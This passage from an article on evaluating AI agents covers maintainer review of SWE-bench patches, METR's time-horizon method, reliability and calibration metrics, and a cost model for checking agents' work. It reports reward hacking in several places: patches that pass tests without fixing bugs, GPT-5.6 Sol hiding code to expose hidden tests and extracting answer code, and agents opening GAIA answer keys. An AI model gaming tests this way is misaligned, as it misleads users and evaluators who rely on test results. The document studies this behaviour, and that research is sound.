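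Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem, despite passing every test. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models. A user may need only ten minutes to tidy poor style, but a patch that doesn't fix the problem is an escaped error for anyone who trusts the tests.

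The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage by giving each one a single attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. It also helped them, because METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to penalize patches for lacking tests. METR doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller for current ones.

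METR found only one problem out of 27 on which the tests had rejected a patch that maintainers would accept. This is limited evidence that the tests are better than OpenAI's audit suggested, because one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and METR covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

### Full credit and partial credit

METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to one they would accept. The 47 human-written patches were, on average, about 90% of the way there. Around 85% of them were at least four-fifths of the way, and 68% were good enough to accept. An agent that produced those patches could therefore score 90%, 85% or 68%, depending on which measure was used.

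Of the ways to score a task, partial credit gives the highest score because it counts unfinished work in proportion to how much of it is done. All-or-nothing scoring, which tau-bench uses, gives the lowest. Comparing one agent's partial-credit score with another's all-or-nothing score makes no sense. This includes scores on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, which has figures of both kinds.

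Partial credit helps developers see whether a failed run came close. It is less useful to users, because a brief with nine of its ten figures right earns 90%, but the user still has to check all ten to find the wrong one.

### METR's time horizon

A pass rate also depends on how hard the tasks are, so two agents that each score 60% on different benchmarks may have very different abilities. METR's time horizon instead measures ability as a length of time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*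 (2026) points out.

METR finds the horizon by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve puts the agent's chance of success at

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer tries different values of *h* and *b* until the curve matches the recorded passes and failures as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

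The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* / 4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. If *b* is 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, or a little over one hour for the same agent. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so raising it from 50% to 80%, which still leaves one result in five wrong, requires much shorter tasks.

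In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three different results. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

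METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the runs count as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years), and leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Based on the model's other scores and the long-term trend, it believes GPT-5.6 Sol isn't far ahead of other leading models.

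The 11.3-hour figure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried to do them honestly. It is still the most relevant of the three figures to a user, who wants the work done and gains nothing from an agent that finds the answers to a test. A user who judged the code only by whether the tests passed would count the cheating runs as successes and think they had something like the 270-hour agent.

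These measurements are imprecise even when there is no dispute over cheating. In an earlier report, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The independence of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is also open to question, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve it before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

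### Who pays for the check

Mialon and colleagues estimate that each GAIA question took two hours of people's time to write and validate. A person needs between 6 and 17 minutes to answer one, so preparing a question took at least seven times as long as answering it. This is worthwhile for a benchmark because the same answer key can grade every agent tested. A user with a new question has no answer key, and asks an agent because nobody has worked out the answer yet.

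The user must therefore repeat a check that the benchmark's designers already did for the grader. An agent that replies "90" to the question about the clinical trial passes, but a careful user still has to find the trial and look up the number. An answer with a link to the right page would be much quicker to check, but it would score the same. Mialon and colleagues say that a useful assistant would cite its sources, and that they left this out because it is hard to grade.

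Software developers can write their own tests, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that passing tests often moves the work of checking onto the user. Developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI tool for code, so the tool usually writes both. If it misunderstands the request, the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and the developer now has to check the tests as well. Agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified are also consistently longer than the human ones, so reviewers have more to read.

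### The case for automatic grading

The alternatives to automatic grading also have serious faults. The four maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. Some of the rejections may reflect standards that have risen since, but METR treats much of the disagreement as noise. An automatic grader gives the same patch the same result every time. Yao and colleagues make this argument for tau-bench, where they put their effort into writing tasks with only one acceptable outcome so that a quick comparison of databases could replace slow and inconsistent human opinions.

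Because the rule is fixed and public, other people can also find and fix its mistakes. Researchers could name the 24 faulty airline tasks and rerun their models on the other 26, which nobody can do with First Page Sage's panel.

A shared grader also makes agents easier to compare, as long as they run under the same conditions. The software around a model, which controls what tools it has and how it uses them, can also affect the score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored about 50% on GAIA with either of two such programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37% with one and 64% with the other, but the better run also used a high reasoning setting, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

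The effort of grading matters most when an agent has to do the same task many times. OpenAI ran o3 on each SWE-bench Verified problem 64 times. That comes to 32,000 patches for the full set, compared with the 296 that METR's four maintainers reviewed.

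## Consistency, robustness and the agent's own confidence

Running a model 64 times on one problem shows whether it gets the same result every time, which a single run can't show. If a benchmark tries each problem only once, a model that solves a problem in half of its attempts will pass or fail that problem by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) measure this and three other properties that an average success rate leaves out. They took all four from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers study how a system fails as well as how often.

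| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
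| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Compliance, harm severity |

That makes twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use that definition, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an agent, which tasks it will be given or what conditions it will run in. They offer metrics that researchers can compute in the meantime. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take the stricter view that a claim about reliability means little unless it comes with a definition of failure, a stated range of use and documented evidence.

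### The same task, run again

Outcome consistency comes from the spread of an agent's results on one task. Suppose the agent passes a share *p* of its runs. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent passes half the time. Dividing by 0.25 puts the spread on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a measure of agreement:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.25 = 1 − 4*p* + 4*p*² = (2*p* − 1)²

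The agent's score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks.

Two agents with the same 50% completion rate can get different scores. The first has a 50% chance of passing each task, so *p* is 0.5 for every task and it scores 0. The second always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, so *p* is either 1 or 0 and it scores 1. Only the second agent fails predictably enough for its owner to work around its failures.

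An agent that takes the profit margin from the wrong column every time may be useless, but it scores a perfect 1 for consistency. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard where the team publishes its results, the least accurate of the 15 agents passes 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passes 71.1% and scores 0.71.

The formula in an earlier preprint mistakenly divided a variance estimate meant for small samples by the largest variance possible at the agent's success rate. That ratio exceeds 1 whenever the runs disagree at all, so an agent that passed four runs out of five scored 0 on the task, the same as an agent that passes half the time. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the corrected formula gives 0.36. The corrected score is still slightly too high when there are few runs. Five runs can't split evenly,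 and an agent that passes half the time scores 0.2 on average, rather than the 0 it would get over an endless series of runs.

Two other measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all of them do. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on every run, its expected pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and its expected pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. An agent that always passes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest gets 90% on both. Many agents will fall somewhere in between. For example, an agent that always passes half its tasks and passes the other half 80% of the time also averages 90%, but its expected pass^5 is 66%.

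Pass@k suits work where picking out the good attempt takes almost no effort, such as code with a trustworthy set of tests. An analyst who gets five different briefs and doesn't know which is right has more to check than with one. Pass^k is closer to what an airline needs from a customer-service agent, since five customers with the same claim should all get the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that approves a refund request in three attempts out of five, and note that the company could be legally liable for the inconsistency.

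The 59% figure relies on a strong assumption of independence. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates gives the wrong answer. Someone who has one agent check another's work can't assume that two 10% error rates combine into 1%, especially if both agents run on the same model.

The remaining consistency metrics measure how the agent reached its result. Two of them compare the lists of actions from different runs. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test, but on the next run it runs the test first, then reads and edits the file. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one list into the other takes two changes to a list of three, so the order scores about 0.33. Resource consistency falls as costs and running times vary more between runs. When the typical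 variation is half the average, the score is *e*^(−0.5), or 0.61. These metrics matter to a person who follows an agent's steps or pays its bills, but hardly at all to somebody who only reads the finished brief.

### Faults, new formats and rephrased requests

Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18%.

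For the fault test, Rabanser and colleagues gave every tool call a 20% chance of going wrong. Most of the faults were timeouts, server errors, broken connections and rate-limit refusals, and a few were incomplete or garbled replies. The agents coped well, with 12 of the 15 scoring 0.95 or more on the dashboard. But the test may be milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault then retries the call itself up to three times, and the chance of success is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent therefore meets a lasting failure in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). On a task with 20 calls, it would meet none about two times in three.

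The environment test changes the form of the data but not its content. For example, a flight record's field `scheduled_departure_time_est` with the value "14:00:00" becomes `scheduledDepartureTimeEst` with the value "2:00 PM". Most agents handle this well too. Rabanser and colleagues say the two tests cover only a small part of what changes in real use.

For the paraphrase test, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each request five times the way people really type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The models differed far more on this test, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for something else. Agents have fewer ways to go wrong on tau-bench, because a customer-service agent has only a short list of tools.

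Oddly, a model can recover from a broken connection but fail when a request is reworded in a casual tone. One reason may be that some of the paraphrases aren't equivalent to the original. A sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of its rewrites confirms that the tower is in France and then asks about Paris, which makes the task easier because the agent no longer has to work out the country or the capital. Other rewrites could just as well lose a detail and make the task harder.

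### Safety as a separate score

GPT-4o also supplies the safety metrics, by reading the record of each run and looking for broken rules. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity covers only the tasks with one, and gives the worst violation in each a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Together they give

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations)

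Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99 times in 100 and does something catastrophic once has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophe would lower that score by 0.0025, and handling typos slightly better could offset the loss. They want people to treat safety as a condition that an agent must meet whatever its other scores are.

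The newest models broke the rules on tau-bench less often than older ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. On the dashboard, however, ten of the 15 agents have harm scores between 0.39 and 0.50, which means their average violation is of medium severity or slightly worse.

### What the agent's confidence is worth

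After an agent finishes a task, the researchers ask it to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it is that the result is right. Inspecting the probabilities inside the model or training a second model to predict failures might work better. But the companies that sell the leading models don't let customers see inside them, and training a second model takes a large set of results that someone has already marked right or wrong. Most users can ask the agent, however. Three metrics compare its ratings with its results.

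Confidence calibration is about averages. The researchers sort the results into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |success rateᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of results in group *i* and *N* is the total. With a well-calibrated agent, a user knows how many errors to expect, since 100 results at 80% confidence should contain about 20. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that automatically blocks a code change when its agent is more than 85% sure of having found a bug. In their example, the agent is right only 55% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and the team blocks dozens of good changes. The agent's calibration is separate from calibrated trust, since a user who has kept a record of how often the agent is right can trust a badly calibrated agent as much as it deserves.

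Discrimination is about ranking. Take every possible pair of one right result and one wrong result, and count how often the agent was more confident in the right one:

discrimination = pairs in which the right result has the higher confidence / all pairs

Statisticians call this the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. They normally count a tie as half a pair, but the formula printed in the paper counts it as zero. A score of 1 means every right result ranks above every wrong one, and random numbers would score 0.5. A user who has time to check only some of the results needs good discrimination to know where to start.

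The Brier score reflects both. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues use, it is

Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. An agent loses the most when it is certain and wrong, and it can't improve its expected score by stating anything other than the true probability.

Suppose an agent delivers 100 results, 10 of which are wrong, and the user has time to check only 10. Assume that checking a wrong result always reveals the error. If the agent's confidence ranks the errors perfectly, the user checks the 10 results with the lowest confidence and finds all 10 errors. If the agent instead states 90% confidence in every result, it is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of its results are right, but the user has no reason to check one result before another. Ten checks then find one error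 on average and leave nine undetected.

| What the agent states | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Errors found in 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every result | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 on average |
| 60% for right results, 50% for wrong ones | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 100% for right results, 0% for wrong ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |

The agent in the middle row is very underconfident, but it is much more useful to this user than the first agent. Yet its Brier score is lower. This is a problem for the overall reliability score, which uses only the Brier score to measure predictability.

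Real agents fall far short of a perfect ranking. The best discrimination on the dashboard is 0.75. At that level, the user would find about three of the 10 errors in 10 checks, if the confidence scores for right and wrong results formed two bell curves of equal width. The user also wouldn't know that there were 10 errors to find. Even a perfect ranking saves little work until the user has learned from experience how good it is. Separately, people may not act on an agent's low confidence at all.

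### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran every task five times, covering 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that have no known grading errors. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where they could. Results still varied from run to run, which they attributed to causes such as rounding differences in the computers' arithmetic.

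The dashboard's tau-bench figures don't quite fit five runs. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy as 82.1%, which matches 64 passes out of 78, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would give 130 results, and no whole number of passes out of 130 rounds to 82.1%. With three runs, a coin toss would score 0.33 for outcome consistency, so the tau-bench scores may overstate the agents' consistency a little more than the paper implies.

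The main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, released 11 months later, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 79.1% and overall reliability from 0.80 to 0.84. Google's cheaper models gained more. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.73 to 0.85.

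These gains look small partly because reliability scores span a narrow range. On the dashboard they run from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%. Nearly every agent does well on robustness, and an agent that almost always fails is fairly consistent, so no agent gets a very low overall score. When the lowest score is 0.69, a rise from 0.73 to 0.85 is large. Charting the two trends side by side therefore makes the lag look worse than it is, and the individual metrics are more informative.

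Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models' scores are probably also higher because failing a task on every run counts as consistent.

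Calibration improved the most. Earlier models often gave high confidence scores to tasks they had failed, while recent models' confidence is much closer to their actual success rates. Anthropic's Claude models are the best calibrated. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7's confidence was consistently lower than its success rate.

Discrimination did not improve in the same way. On GAIA it stayed flat or got worse. On tau-bench the paper reports a general improvement, but some of its captions describe most models' confidence as no better than random and only that of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modestly useful. The evidence is thin either way, because an agent with 80% accuracy fails only about five of the 26 tasks, and its discrimination score depends heavily on its confidence in those five.

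Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest accuracy on the dashboard, but its discrimination of 0.54 is tied for the lowest. Its Brier score would have been higher if it had reported its average success rate as its confidence after every task. An agent that does this scores 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the success rate, which is about 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both benchmarks. It actually scored 0.82 on tau-bench and 0.80 on GAIA. A user who knew its average success rate from past work could have predicted its results slightly better from that rate than from its confidence scores. This is also true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not of GPT-5.5.

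An agent's reliability on one kind of work is also a poor guide to its reliability on another. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, apparently GAIA.

The final results add four models to those in the preprint: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. Before the final runs, the team also blocked several ways for agents to get GAIA's answers. Agents had been able to open a folder containing an answer file, and many had opened a copy of the answer key on the web.

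### Low confidence on CORE-Bench

Agents still fail many tasks in GAIA and tau-bench. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied four of the metrics to CORE-Bench v1.1, a benchmark that agents have nearly mastered, with the best scoring between 97% and 100%. In each of its 39 tasks, the agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper, makes the code run and reports a particular result. The researchers ran each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times in OpenAI's coding software Codex CLI and asked for a confidence score at the end of every run.

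The agents passed 93% of the runs, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%. A user who took that confidence literally would expect about 68 errors in 100 results and find about seven. Ranking the results by confidence wouldn't help the user find those errors, because no agent's confidence separated right results from wrong ones better than random guessing.

Confidence fell as more of the agent's commands failed, but the number of failed commands had no relation to success. This is plausible because getting somebody else's research code to run usually means hitting several errors, and an agent that fixes an error hasn't done worse than one that never hit it. The wording of the question may have contributed to the drop in confidence. Rabanser and colleagues told the agent in their confidence prompts to consider whether it ran into errors. If Nadgir and colleagues used similar wording,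 they steered the agents towards the wrong evidence.

If every run covered all 39 tasks, each agent failed about 14 times on average, perhaps on only a handful of tasks. With so few failures, a weak ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones could have gone unnoticed. The 61-point gap between confidence and success is much too large to be explained by the small number of failures. Stated confidence was also too low here but too high on tau-bench, so a user can't correct it by always subtracting a fixed amount, such as 20 points.

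Nadgir and colleagues found that the more accurate agents were also more consistent, though they stress that the sample is small. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an agent with an overall success rate of *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum rises from 0 at a 50% success rate to 0.74 at 93%.

These scores apply to a model used with a particular version of the software around it. GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one, in which it issued fewer commands and wrote much less. Pan and colleagues argue that any change to the model, prompt or tools should be followed by new tests of whatever it affects. By that standard, a team that has recorded an agent's errors for six months may have to start again after an update.

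### Whether better agents will make this unnecessary

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on accuracy alone to make an agent reliable unless the agent is perfect. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by stating 100% confidence every time. But imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail and how well they cope with rephrased requests. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues expect this to last because researchers keep building harder benchmarks as the models improve.

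CORE-Bench allows a partial test of the argument, because agents there are close to perfect accuracy. The argument holds for consistency, which can't be very low when accuracy is 93%. It fails for confidence, which was further from actual accuracy than on the harder benchmarks. Greater accuracy also makes the remaining errors harder to find by chance. A user who checks results at random needs, on average, two checks to find each error when half the results are wrong, and about 14 when 7% are wrong.

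People could also object that reliability in this sense isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but wouldn't be useful. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say users should drop or reweight any metric that conflicts with what they want from the agent.

### The trouble with equal weights

The overall score is an unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is an average of three parts, so outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, the same share as the steadiness of the agent's costs. Robustness makes up a third, but it does little to distinguish the agents because 12 of the 15 score above 0.9 on it.

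Different weights would produce a different ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes third overall but ties for last on discrimination, which matters to a user who relies on the agent's confidence to pick out doubtful results. GPT-5.5, sixth overall, has the second-best discrimination at 0.74. A company whose agent issues refunds with nobody watching would look first at outcome consistency and safety, and the overall score leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues call the equal weights a default and advise people to look at the metrics that matter for their own use. Pan and colleagues would add recoverability and governability, meaning roughly whether people can recover from an agent's failures and keep it under control.

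No choice of weights would bring in the time a person spends checking, because none of the twelve metrics records it.

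## When checking an agent's work is worth the time

How much checking an agent's work needs depends on the agent's accuracy, consistency and confidence, and also on how long its errors take to find and how much harm they do if nobody finds them. An agent that is right 99% of the time may need a careful check in one job and none in another.

### Why people check an agent that is usually right

A person who hands a task to an agent is usually still responsible for the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) points out that workers in medicine, finance and law can now delegate a task but stay responsible for whether it is done right. Most of the chatbot users in F-Secure's survey also saw checking as their own job.

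The harm from a missed error can also far outweigh the time a check takes. If a board will act on a profit margin, for example, even a small chance that the figure is wrong can justify spending a few minutes checking it against the filing.

Users could save most of this effort by checking only the wrong drafts, but they can't easily tell in advance which ones those are. The agent's own confidence helps only a little, as the Princeton results showed, and a task that looks ordinary may be one the agent does badly. Lijo cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked a task that resembled normal consulting work but that GPT-4 handled poorly. Consultants got it right 84.5% of the time without GPT-4, 70.6% with it, and 60.0% with it plus an introduction to writing prompts. Some of them may have had doubts and submitted the answer anyway because little depended on it, but there was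 no obvious sign that GPT-4 would do the task badly.

Companies may also struggle to pass the checking to someone else. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs to know the context of the work, so an outsider would check it less well. The paper gives no data for this, and the argument is weaker for routine work such as checking a revenue figure, which anyone who can read a filing can do.

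### The cheapest amount of checking

Lijo treats the decision whether to check as a calculation. His paper is a single-author preprint, but its mathematics comes from the theory of search that Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. A person looking for an error in a draft is much like a lookout scanning the sea for a ship that may not be there.

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*. If it does, the user takes *k* minutes on average to find the error, and the chance that they haven't found it after *V* minutes of checking is *e*^(−*V*/*k*). When *k* is 5, a user finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. An error the user finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one the user misses takes up *c* minutes later, where *c* is greater than *R*.

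Once the draft has arrived, the expected number of minutes still to come is

*V* + *q*(1 − *e*^(−*V*/*k*))*R* + *q* *e*^(−*V*/*k*)*c*

This adds up the checking time, the expected repairs and the expected cost of escaped errors. One more minute of checking costs a minute. It turns up an error with probability (*q*/*k*)*e*^(−*V*/*k*), and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. The longer the user has already looked, the less likely the next minute is to find anything, so the user should stop when its expected saving has fallen to one minute:

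(*q*/*k*)*e*^(−*V*/*k*)(*c* − *R*) = 1

Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k*/(*c* − *R*)

If the error rate *q* is below the threshold *q*₀, even the first minute of checking is not worth the time, and the user should use the draft as it is.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error costs 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is then 5/590, or 0.85%. If the agent gets 10% of its drafts wrong, the user should spend 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes, checking each one. Putting other error rates into the same formula gives:

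| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Drafts used with an error in them | Expected minutes with the best check | Expected minutes with no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 min | 98% | 0.85% | 30.4 | 300 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 | 60 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% | 3 | 3 |

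For the 10% agent, a 12-minute check saves about 42 minutes per draft. For the 1% agent, checking saves about four seconds, so a user near the threshold loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. The decision also depends on how much time an escaped error wastes. If it wasted only 30 minutes, the threshold would be 25%, and checking the 10% agent's work would not be worth the time.

### Why a better agent doesn't mean fewer escaped errors

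In the table, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error whether the agent gets 50% of its drafts wrong or 1%. When the agent improves, a sensible user spends less time checking, and the extra errors that get through the shorter check exactly offset the errors the agent no longer makes. Cutting the agent's error rate from 10% to 1% saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. The share of drafts that go out with an error falls only once the agent is good enough for the user to stop checking altogether.

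Because the formula contains a logarithm, leaderboard scores are also a poor guide to time saved. If the stakes are high enough to put the threshold below 0.1%, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves *k* ln 10 minutes of checking. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves the same amount, though it adds only 0.9 points to a leaderboard score instead of 9.

A user who still checks the agent's work can let fewer errors escape by making them easier to find. Suppose the agent links every figure to its line in the filing, which halves the average search from 5 minutes to 2.5. With the 10% agent, the best check shortens from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and escaped errors halve to 0.42% of drafts. Halving the agent's error rate instead would shorten the check to 8.9 minutes and leave escaped errors at 0.85%. Including repairs and the time later lost to escaped errors, the expected total falls to 11.4 minutes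 with easier checking and 14.4 with the better agent.

### The cost of trusting too much or too little

These results assume that the user knows the agent's error rate. If the user believes the rate is *m* times lower than it is, Lijo shows that the loss per draft is

*k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

as long as the user still checks a little. Take a user who believes the 10% agent is wrong only 1% of the time. This user checks for less than a minute and seems to save about 12 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of the drafts now go out with an error in them, ten times as many as before, and the extra errors cost about 46 minutes per draft later on. The net loss is 33.5 minutes, none of which shows on the clock while the user is working.

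A user who instead under-trusts the agent tenfold loses only about 7 minutes per draft. Lijo concludes that people who are going to misjudge an agent should trust it too little rather than too much. This conclusion depends on measuring the mistake as a ratio. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time, under-trusting it tenfold means believing that every draft is wrong, which is a much stranger belief than thinking that 1% are. Over-trust also does little harm near the threshold. A user who never checks an agent with a 2% error rate loses about 2.5 minutes per draft.

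### How many clean drafts justify not checking

A user may stop checking once the agent's error rate is below the threshold, but first has to find out that rate. Lijo uses a standard rule for cases where no errors have been found yet. If the true error rate were exactly *q*₀, the chance that *n* audited drafts would all be clean is (1 − *q*₀)^*n*, which falls to 5% at about *n* = 3/*q*₀. For a threshold of 0.85%, the user would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them. An analyst who gets one brief each working day would need well over a year.

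An agent that is good enough can still fail this test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, which is below the threshold, it has only about a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. To have a 70% chance, it would need an error rate of 0.1%. A user who decides in advance to tolerate one error needs about 560 drafts instead of 352.

Ordinary checks don't fully count as audits either. The best check on the 10% agent's work misses about 8% of the errors, so a draft that passes it may still be wrong. The drafts must also be the kind the user wants to stop checking, and the user may have to restart the count when the agent is updated. Few users will ever collect enough clean drafts if the stakes are high and updates are frequent. The number is manageable for low-stakes work, where 29 clean drafts are enough at a threshold of 10%.

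### What the formula assumes

The results depend on five assumptions. A draft contains at most one error that matters, the chance of missing it follows the exponential curve, and repairs always work. The user minimises expected minutes, counting in full the time later lost to errors. The user also decides in advance how long to check and reads the whole draft, even after finding an error.

Lijo tried two other search curves. With either one, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of escaped errors rises or falls as the agent changes. The result about over-trust holds up better. In all 12 comparisons with these curves, over-trusting users were at least as fast and let through at least as many errors, and in 11 they were faster and let more through. Lijo proves this result for any search curve, provided the other assumptions hold.

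If users stop at the first error they find, the share of drafts with an escaped error is no longer constant. It falls from 0.84% for an agent with a 2% error rate to 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%, so slightly more errors escape with a better agent. Users keep checking a draft only while they have found nothing, and they give up when the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%. With a worse agent, users find and fix an error in more drafts before that point, so fewer drafts are left with that 0.85% chance.

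Real drafts can contain several errors, and people sometimes "correct" a figure that was right. The exponential curve also assumes that a search is never quite finished, which fits a thousand lines of code better than a one-page brief. If a brief has nine figures, someone who carefully compares all nine with the filings has finished checking. If that takes 27 minutes and catches every error, it may make sense to check either everything or nothing, and the constant 0.85% no longer applies.

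### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of his predictions on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed briefs of this kind. Each brief contained three figures for each of three companies, taken from filings newer than the model's training data. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so checking all nine lines was worth the 27 minutes only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

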